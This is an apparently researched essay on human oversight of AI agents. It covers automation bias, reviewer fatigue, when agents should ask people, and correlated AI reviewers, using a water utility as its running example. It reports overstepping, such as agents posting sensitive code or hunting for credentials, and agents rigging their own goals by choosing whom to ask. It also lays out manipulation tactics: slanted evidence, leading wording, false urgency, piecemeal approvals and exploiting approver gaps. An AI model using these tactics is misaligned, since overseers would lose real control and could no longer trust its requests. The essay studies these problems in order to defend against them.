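The manager replaces two thirds of the pipes although only one fifth are failing. The expected cost is the same as with no test, because replacing sound pipes uses up all the savings from avoided bursts. When the chance that a flagged pipe is failing is exactly 30%, the manager has no preference between replacing it and leaving it. If the test instead flagged 58% of sound pipes, the manager would prefer to replace the flagged pipes, and the result would be almost the same.

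With any honest test, the manager would replace at most about 67 of the 100 pipes. The manager needs at least 30% of the replaced pipes to be failing, and only 20 of the 100 are, so the limit is 20 divided by 0.3.

An AI system could choose such a test without intending to manipulate anyone. If the utility scored the system only on the number of bursts, it would choose the adviser's test over the earlier one, because the adviser's test leads to no bursts instead of two. Telling the manager exactly how accurate the test is wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the manager knows this and updates correctly.

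A second test that the adviser didn't choose would help. If the manager applied the earlier test to each flagged pipe, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, the expected cost of a flagged pipe would fall from $30,000 to $15,300. The second test is valuable because the adviser's test has left the manager so close to indifferent.

### A test of who decides

Going by these models, someone who approves a proposal should count as having real authority only if the outcome would have changed had they held different views, and if they could have found out that the proposal was wrong.

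A manager who signs everything without opening the file seems to lack influence over the decision. If the manager came to believe that pumps mattered more than pipes, the same list would still be approved. Being able to detect a mistake doesn't help either, because the manager never reads the list.

A manager who approves every plan an AI system proposes may still influence its decisions. The system might have learned what the manager rejects and propose only acceptable plans, in which case a change in the manager's views would eventually change the proposals. This can be tested by changing the manager's stated priorities and checking whether the proposals change.

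A doctor who rightly trusts a better diagnostician is in a different position. The doctor's own hunch about a patient doesn't change the diagnosis, so the diagnostician has real authority over it. But the doctor chose to rely on the diagnostician because of a good track record, and would stop if the record got worse. That gives the doctor real authority over whether to defer, provided somebody checks the diagnoses against what later turns out to be true. The doctor and patient still have to choose a treatment, which depends on what the patient wants.

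A minister who picks from three options that an AI system selected can influence the decision only within that list. A minister who cares about cost will choose the cheapest, and one who cares about speed will choose the fastest. But a minister who would have preferred a fourth option still gets one of the three. Officials could find flaws in the listed options by studying them, but this would not reveal that the system had left out a better one. The minister could ask for the rejected options, or have someone else draw up a list before the system's list arrives.

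Influence also comes in degrees. If the manager in the persuasion example required a 40% chance of failure instead of 30%, the adviser would have to choose a test that flagged only 50 out of 100 pipes. The manager's stricter requirement would change the outcome, but the adviser would still be choosing the evidence to suit its own aims.

Crick (2026) points out in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer who reaches an independent view also needs the practical power to act on it in the time available.

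### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded to 97% of the important events, while students with one responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to point out, although the gauges showed them clearly.

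Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool, though six people is a very small group.

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. People are therefore least dependable at correcting a system when it is usually right, which is when organisations most want to use it.

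*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from November 2026 in which 48 physicians used an AI to help them classify heart sounds. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

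The physicians didn't simply copy the AI, since anyone who always followed it at the end would have got every answer wrong. They rejected many bad answers one at a time without concluding that the system had become unreliable. A physician in that position may trust the AI again the day after overriding it.

One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve their performance. In the last stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the gap may be due to chance, but the result still weakens the case for this popular remedy, which the previous section also considered for analysts. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

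People also do badly at checking what coding agents propose. In an Anthropic experiment quoted by the newsletter writer mvidmar, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's automatic mode caught 89%.

A tool's influence on how someone sees a problem is even harder to notice. Requarth distinguishes spotting a bad suggestion from realising that a tool has changed which questions seem worth asking. In one experiment he describes, people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and most didn't notice. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. In another experiment, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance on law-school admission questions but judged it less accurately.

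Reviewers also need to avoid rejecting correct recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones will prevent 20 mistakes and introduce 95 new ones. The review is worthwhile only if a missed mistake does more than 4.75 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may be true for a burst pipe under a hospital but not for a minor repair. A utility could measure both rejection rates by adding some cases with known answers to the reviewers' queue.

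### Foss on the human in the loop

Nicolai Foss, a management scholar, applied the idea of real authority to AI agents in his essay *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* (7 November 2026). He starts from the trial in which analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, and argues that an agent can strongly influence a decision without formally making it. He doesn't treat the 86% as an estimate of how often experts defer in general.

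According to Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026), Foss thinks oversight requires expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. Expertise means knowing what would make a recommendation questionable. Independent judgement means considering alternatives instead of starting from the agent's assumptions. Effective authority means having enough time and information, and no pressure to approve.

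Heil gives an example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Participants carefully checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but didn't check whether anyone had updated them that year, and nobody had. They had the expertise to ask about this, but the answer had led them to check something else.

The heart-sound study suggests that Foss's condition of independent judgement is harder to meet than it looks. Physicians who answered first had formed an independent view, but they were still swayed once they saw the AI's answer. Reviewers may need something that ensures their own view is still considered, such as a rule that a third person settles every disagreement.

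Foss also distinguishes several approvals from several independent evaluations. Suppose three departments each recommend an investment, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The file would contain three signatures whether or not the departments evaluated the investment independently. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if all three relied on the same AI system, they could have accepted the same mistaken premise, and the chance could be as high as 10%.

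His third concern is how people acquire expertise. Foss cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation takes away routine work but leaves people responsible for unusual situations, without the practice they need to handle them. If junior analysts routinely accept an agent's choice of method, they may never learn to compare methods. Foss thinks this depends on how organisations arrange the work, since an agent that presents competing approaches and their assumptions could support people's judgement. He also accepts that AI may be better placed to make some decisions.

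Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put more of the blame on design. Companies tell users to audit and double-check agents' work but provide almost none of the mechanisms users would need to do it well. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give overseers' needs as much priority as agents' capabilities. Theirs is a position paper, and it does not test how well such designs would work.

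### Recommendations that a system won't give

A manager who works hard to stay independent may still face a system that gives the same recommendation whatever the organisation's priorities are. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, calls the range of recommendations that a system can realistically produce its behavioural feasible set. The developer largely fixes this range through alignment, the further training that makes a model follow chosen values. In symbols:

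F(x) = { p : D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ }

Here x is the situation, and p₀ describes how often the system recommends each option when asked neutrally. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far another pattern of recommendations, p, departs from p₀. The limit κ is the largest departure the system's training allows. An organisation can move the system within F by changing its instructions, but can't make F bigger.

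The formula implies that strong defaults are very hard to reverse. If a system recommends one of two options 90% of the time, κ must be at least 0.51 before most of its recommendations can switch to the other. This minimum rises to 1.61 if the system recommends that option 99% of the time, and to 2.76 at 99.9%.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the problem or halt production to find the source. Park asked each model 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A switch means that a model mostly favoured the cautious option with neutral wording but came to favour the other under pressure.

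| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution at first | Switches under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two versions of Llama provide the best evidence that alignment causes the rigidity, because they share an architecture. For the commercial models, which are now old, Park could only infer this cause from behaviour. Those models also differed from each other. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini switched in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, but neither ever switched in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

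Park also had the two Llama models rank five groups whose interests a company might consider. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. After alignment, the figures were 28% and 42%. The rankings were about equally lopsided in both versions, so alignment replaced one set of priorities with another instead of making the model neutral.

Park's method fits the test of who decides, because he changed the organisation's stated priorities and checked whether the recommendation changed. A company that follows such a system's advice has in effect let the developer settle some of its trade-offs. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the company delegates to a system whose limits a third party controls. He also suggests that companies might choose to delegate contentious decisions because a system that rules out some options can end an internal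 argument. They could then gradually lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves.

But rigidity isn't always a defect. Every kind of pressure in the experiment pushed towards the less cautious option, and a threat of bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food any safer. Many boards would want an adviser that kept recommending a halt. In the ten dilemmas where the unaligned Llama initially favoured caution, it did so by only 58% to 42% on average, so a small push was enough to change its answer. These changes may reflect a weak grasp of the problem more than useful flexibility.

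Park concludes that better prompting can't fix the problem, but the experiment used deliberately simple prompts. A company might have more success by supplying detailed facts and explaining its legal duties. The results are stronger evidence that short appeals to profit or survival don't change these models' recommendations than that no prompt could. The manager can also always reject the recommendation, so the developer's values determine the outcome only to the extent that managers defer to the model.

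### When deferring is right

Deferring to someone who knows more is often rational. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, a doctor gets it right for 80% of patients, an AI system gets it right for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the system will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always insisted on their own answer would misdiagnose ten more patients in every 100 than one who always deferred.

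The doctor should override the system only with a reason to think this case is one of the 8. For example, the patient may have mentioned something that isn't in the record, or have a condition that was missing from the system's tests. Feeling sure isn't enough, because the doctor presumably felt fairly sure about many of the 18 too.

It is right to defer to an adviser who has a better record on similar cases, provided that someone else compiled that record and both parties want the same outcome. The manager in the persuasion example had an honest report from a well-understood test, but the adviser wanted a different outcome, and the manager gained nothing by following the report. The question must also be one the adviser can know more about, such as which pipes are likely to fail, rather than what the utility should care about.

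Even when deferring to an AI system is rational, a doctor who always defers performs exactly as well as the system alone, and so provides no protection against its mistakes. Organisations tend to ignore this. A hospital can reasonably tell its doctors to follow the system, but it can't then count them as a safeguard. It needs some other check, such as an audit of how patients fared.

In *The Death of Judgment?*, Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that each decision to defer to AI during a career may be sound, but together these decisions erode the abilities that human control depends on (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). Institutions make this worse if they demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. Urging people to think for themselves won't solve the problem,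 because they aren't deferring out of timidity or carelessness.

Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't include this effect. Their principal can choose to become informed again whenever that is worthwhile, but a doctor who hasn't made an unaided diagnosis for five years may no longer be able to make one. Because the model counts the gain from checking today's case but not the skill that checking preserves, it understates the value of staying in practice.

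Doctors could keep up their skills, at no risk to patients, by diagnosing old cases with known outcomes without the system's help. This would also show the hospital whether its doctors could still tell if the system had got worse. The hospital could remove the imbalance that Smith describes by picking some cases at random and asking the doctor for written reasons, whether or not the doctor accepted the recommendation. Both measures take doctors' time, and a hospital that adopted the system to save time will be tempted to drop them first.

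## When the AI asks a person for a decision

An AI agent that works alone for hours decides whether and when to involve a person, whereas a doctor who reviews an AI system's diagnoses sees every one. In an AI-originated request, the AI system chooses to ask a person for a fact, a permission or a judgement, and chooses when and how to ask. A program that stops for a signature at the same step every time doesn't make such requests, because its designers chose the step.

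### What systems ask for

| Request | At the water utility | Who or what could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | Does the valve on Mill Lane still close? | Records, an inspection, or anyone who knows |
| A permission | May I shut off the main on Mill Lane tonight? | Someone with the authority to allow it |
| A value judgement | Is a cheaper repair worth a second day without water? | Someone entitled to set the utility's priorities |
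| Help with a problem | These pressure readings contradict each other. What could cause that? | Anyone with the relevant skill |

A system can sometimes find a fact by itself, but it can't get permission that way, or learn from data how much the utility should care about a second day without water. A request for a value judgement can also look like a request for a fact. For example, the answer to "Which repair is more efficient?" depends on whether residents' time counts.

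In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped work. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), get diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) or get approval before acting (11%). Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That suggests Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but the study couldn't show whether it was stopping at the right moments.

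### Control over the question

If an AI system doesn't tell a manager about a planned water shutoff, the manager can't refuse it. If the system asks only after a crew has dug the trench, refusing has become expensive. If it asks the manager to choose between Tuesday and Wednesday, the manager may never consider leaving the water on. The manager keeps formal authority in all three cases, but the system has taken some of the real authority by choosing whether, when or how to ask.

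The form of a request seems to affect how closely people look at it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans are more debatable than routine commands, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, an agent that can present the same work as one plan or as forty commands has some influence over how closely people check that work.

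### What asking is worth

Suppose the utility's system is considering whether to shut off a main tonight for a repair. The shutoff is worth $10,000 if the street can manage without water and does $10,000 of harm if it can't, and the system puts the chance that it can at 0.6. Doing nothing is worth zero. In thousands of dollars, with c for the cost of asking:

| What the system does | Average result |
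| --- | --- |
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Asks someone who always knows | 0.6 × 10 − c = 6 − c |
| Asks someone who is wrong with probability e | 6 − 10e − c |
| Asks someone who approves everything | 2 − c |

Each mistake loses 10 units of value, because the person either blocks a shutoff worth 10 or allows one that does 10 units of harm. If asking loses 1 unit, it is better than acting alone as long as the person is wrong less than 30% of the time. If the person approves everything, the system does what it would have done anyway, and the request adds only the appearance of consent. That can be worse than not asking, because the log will record that a person agreed.

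In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when a program should ask its user. His example, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked when it was in between. With the shutoff figures, if the person always knows the right answer and the penalty for asking is 1, the system should ask when the probability that the shutoff is a good idea is between 10% and 90%. If the penalty is 3, the range shrinks to 30–70%, and at 5 it disappears.

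The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. Someone in a hurry loses more if help doesn't arrive, so the program can act at a lower probability. Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before turning to their calendars, and had LookOut delay its offers to match.

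### Why a system would leave the decision to a person

LookOut had no reason to resist being turned down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a more capable system would have such a reason. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait so that a person can stop it. Disabling the off switch counts as acting at once. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

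If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, since the person will stop only harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Good used the same reasoning to prove that free information is harmless. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could help or harm.

Because people make mistakes, the system's confidence affects whether it should wait for their decision. In the shutoff example, if asking carries no penalty and the system would otherwise act, waiting gains 10(1 − p) − 10e, where p is the system's probability that the shutoff is a good idea and e is the person's error rate. The system should wait only if the person is wrong less often than it expects the shutoff to be. At 60% confidence, it should wait for a person who errs up to 40% of the time, but at 95% confidence the limit is 5%. A system that is certain would wait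 only for someone who never errs, even if its certainty is unjustified.

An AI system is sometimes right not to let a person overrule it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident system might wrongly treat a utility manager in a similar way.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted, it became less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone. The proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough.

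The game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. Current agents can read company files and search the web, so the assumption doesn't hold for most of the work they do.

### Several agents and one person

The burden of asking is harder to determine when many agents want answers from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can either search the records for that information or do work that doesn't require it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to searching, interrupting, answering and each period of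 delay.

Suppose there's a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer, so the next search's chance of success falls to 21%, then 14%, 8% and 4%. With the penalties used in one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent that has already asked a person should keep searching until five searches have failed, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person replies. When it should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is low, the agent should ask immediately, but if it equals eight periods of delay, the agent should search up to three times before asking.

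An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner than an agent with nothing else to do. The busy agent loses little by asking because it can keep working until the person answers, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

Wang and colleagues proved that if a person answers agents' questions in order of priority score, no score based on each agent's task alone can always produce the best order. In their example, delay does the most harm to agent A's task, but A's search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. B's search has a 10% chance, and C can only get its answer from the person.

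| Agents waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

A should go first when only A and B are waiting. If C is also waiting, B should go first, because A's search will probably succeed while the person is answering B, and the person can then turn to C. Choosing the wrong order adds only a little to the cost, less than 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

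Wang and colleagues propose estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18–31% below that of simple rules such as always asking. Most of that reduction comes from weighing each agent's options sensibly. The policy's cost was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that did this but ignored competition for the person's time, though the difference reached 12.1% with 48 tasks in separate simulations.

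In the model, the person's answers are always correct and agents never guess, so it is little help in understanding tired or careless approval. It also minimises cost rather than loss of control, so a coordinator following it would put an urgent question about a delivery ahead of a less urgent one about whether the project still makes sense, unless somebody had given the second question a high weight.

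### Models ask less when they act

These calculations describe when a system should ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when ten models actually do, using 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs designed to differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks the model to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

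Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40.0% to 6.7%. Flash-Lite had agreed with the human annotators more than any other model did, so a utility that picked its agent by that score would have chosen one that hardly ever asked when acting.

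Several things changed between the two settings, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop. The acting models had to construct their own action instead of seeing a proposed one, and they saw no mention of permission, although they could always ask a question. Some may have chosen milder actions that needed no approval. That probably explains only part of the drop, because the models still used the proposed tool in 60–84% of runs.

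High agreement with people can also come from a bad rule. A simple keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios matched the annotators' majority view 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Rewording the same question changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

The scenarios were synthetic, and the annotators were three computer-science students who often disagreed. When an instruction didn't cover the proposed action, models became far less willing to take it, but the students still mostly favoured acting. The models' scores are therefore not exact rates of good or bad judgement. The finding that models asked less often is more reliable, because it compares each model with itself.

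Agents that don't ask can do things nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there. The agents could take either a permitted or a forbidden route, and a simulated user answered if they asked.

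Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a task (23.5%) than under malicious pressures planted in their surroundings (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may have prevented some of these actions, because the simulated user refused any forbidden proposal. But the agents chose when to ask, so the difference may also reflect easier tasks or more cautious models.

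### Too many requests

Asking more often would help only if people kept paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company put the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine.

Better evidence comes from the experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these early on, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. But that doesn't as easily explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later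 in the session.

In the shutoff example, a perfect reviewer adds 4 to the average result before any deduction for asking. A reviewer who approves every good action and catches 13.6% of the bad ones adds 0.54, and one who catches 5% adds 0.2. If the deduction is 1 per request, the utility would do better to let the system act alone than to ask either of the two imperfect reviewers.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic says that 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks off. People also review less when the work is harder to follow. Among programs that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

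Anthropic responded by making automatic approval the default for most individual and team users in August. Another AI system checks each action that could do damage and blocks it if it looks dangerous or unauthorised. The agent then tries another approach, but the product goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those with automatic approval and 6.3% with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

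Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. This is probably the best way to reduce excessive requests, because an agent that can't damage anything important has much less to ask about. It won't work for a utility whose system has to operate real valves, so managers there should save their attention for actions that are hard to reverse or whose merits are seriously in doubt.

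### Leading wording

A request for a decision can be leading even if everything in it is true. A system could ask a manager "Shall I go ahead with the safer option?" or "Shall I cut off water to 200 homes tonight?" Both might accurately describe the same shutoff, but the first makes refusal sound reckless. In the trial with the farming cooperative, an agent that argued honestly for one side had a large effect on experts' choices.

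Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it built its automatic approver. The agent might justify an action by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved it earlier", so the approver receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, it did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its tools. People may benefit from something similar, such as a fixed form that states what will happen, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it before giving the system's reasons. For value judgements, the manager also needs the strongest argument for refusing.

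### Artificial deadlines

Suppose a manager who answers immediately is wrong 30% of the time, and one who takes a day to check is wrong 5% of the time. With the shutoff figures, the quick answer is worth 3 and the careful one 5.5, before subtracting any loss from the delay. If waiting a day loses 1, the manager should check. But if the system reports that waiting will lose 4, answering now looks better, by 3 to 1.5. The system can get a less careful answer by exaggerating the urgency, and might do so unintentionally if its objective penalises delay too heavily.

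When an AI asks for a decision, it should state who set the deadline and what will happen if nobody answers. If a busy user ignored LookOut, it left the calendar unchanged. At level 6 of the old automation scale, the system acts unless someone objects in time. Doing nothing is usually safer, but not when a water main has already burst. A utility can agree in advance which emergency actions the system may take without asking.

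### A large decision in small pieces

Suppose a pressure-control scheme costs $150,000 in five equal stages and saves $100,000, but only once it is complete. A manager who saw the whole scheme would reject it. But if the system first gets approval for two stages as "trial work", the utility will have spent $60,000, and finishing the scheme will cost $90,000 and save $100,000. A sensible manager who ignores money already spent should then approve each remaining stage. The utility ends up $50,000 worse off, even though most of the approvals were individually correct.

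Small requests can also avoid scrutiny by staying below a spending limit, or they can tire the reviewer. And a system may treat one approval as covering more than the person meant. In March, Anthropic's automatic approver missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's instruction to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

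The approver treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and managers can apply the same rule to projects. The system should present the whole plan and its total cost before the first stage, show the running total with each later request, and ask for approval again if the plan changes. Long projects often can't be fully planned at the start, so the manager can approve a first stage as an experiment, provided that the system estimates the cost of the later stages and the manager has decided what result would justify them.

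### Questions that the system never asks

If an AI doesn't ask before acting, the person has no chance to refuse. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal record of agents' mistakes. When a user said "cancel my job", one agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent couldn't log in, so it began searching for other credentials. The first agent needed to know which job the user meant and the second needed permission, but both went ahead without asking.

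Written rules help more than general advice to be careful. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy on when to ask, they followed it with 97.3–100% accuracy. They also acted correctly at all 17 decision points taken from a test of retail agents. However, somebody has to foresee a situation to write a rule for it, and the gaps appeared where the instructions were ambiguous.

To find the cases that the rules miss, a utility could regularly pick some decisions that the system made without asking and have the managers responsible say whether they would have wanted to be asked. The system wouldn't choose these decisions, just as it doesn't choose which pipes are inspected at random. The reviews would take some of the managers' attention, but usually at a time when nothing is urgent.

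### Questions chosen for their answers

A system can also ask a question because it knows what the answer will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal from people while already being scored on how well they meet it. In its example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks a parent which to aim for. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

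The researchers trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent on each side, money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the trained agent did | Its real score | Best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Went to ask the mother, although it knew what she would say | 9.5 | 9.9 |
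| Both "doctor" | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Equally likely to say either, independently | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the question was pointless, but the agent couldn't count the money as success until the answer was on record. In the second, it avoided asking because the answer would have given it a hard goal, and without the answer it had an even chance of an easy one. At a utility, a system that must follow whatever priority a senior manager sets could ask the finance director, who wants fewer repairs, instead of the head of customer service, who wants fewer interruptions. Its question could be honest, and it would then do exactly as it was told. Unlike the adviser in the previous section, which influenced the manager by choosing a test, this system influences its own instructions by choosing whom to ask.

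Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with. Preventing that isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program is rewarded when white wins or when black wins, and also which colour it plays, so that it normally plays to win. If the program swaps the two rewards before the flip, each is still equally likely, but it is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier. Their stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceability, is that the goal depends only on facts the agent can't affect.

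One way to meet this condition is to define the goal by what people would have said if the system had behaved in some fixed way. An agent told to follow whatever instruction will be in an envelope in an hour can write the instruction itself. If it must instead follow the instruction that would have been there had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change which instruction it has to follow. In the grid experiments, the fixed behaviour was to go straight to the mother, and agents trained this way used the best strategies in the table.

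It's much harder to work out what a manager would have said than what a simulated parent would have. Armstrong and colleagues also think that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so preventing rigging conflicts with human control. A utility that wants to be able to change its mind therefore has to leave the system some way to influence its decisions. It can limit this influence by deciding in advance who answers which kind of question, and by occasionally having someone else put the same question to a second manager who hasn't seen the system's version.

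## When AI systems consult one another

An AI system that needs a fact, a second opinion or permission doesn't have to wait for a manager, because another AI system can often supply it within seconds. AI-to-AI consultation means that one system seeks information, advice or approval from another, and no person reads the exchange before it leads to action. It has four main forms:

| Form | At the water utility | What a person reading the exchange could have supplied |
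| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent directs sub-agents | A planning agent has one agent read inspection records and another price the repairs | A memory of what the managers originally asked for |
| One model reviews another's work | A second model checks the estimates of which pipes will fail | Experience that neither model has, and so different mistakes |
| Agents of different organisations exchange information or bargain | The utility's agent settles dates and prices with a contractor's agent | A sense of which terms the utility would never accept |
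| One AI approves another's action | A safety model allows tonight's shutoff | The authority to allow it |

A single repair could involve all four. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents under a single governance. This distinction matters to the utility because it can read its own agents' messages and change their instructions, but it can't do either with a contractor's agent.

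### What agreement is worth

Suppose three advisers each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a pipe will fail. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as one adviser alone.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent opinions in a group of n, where r is the average correlation between their mistakes:

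effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of independent votes from the variance of an average. If each of n votes has variance v and any two have correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes would have the same variance, so that is the effective number. Ten systems with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

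The formula describes how much averaging reduces variation in the result, so it doesn't directly measure how often a majority will be right. But it explains why ten approvals in a file might deserve little more confidence than one.

### How often models make the same mistakes

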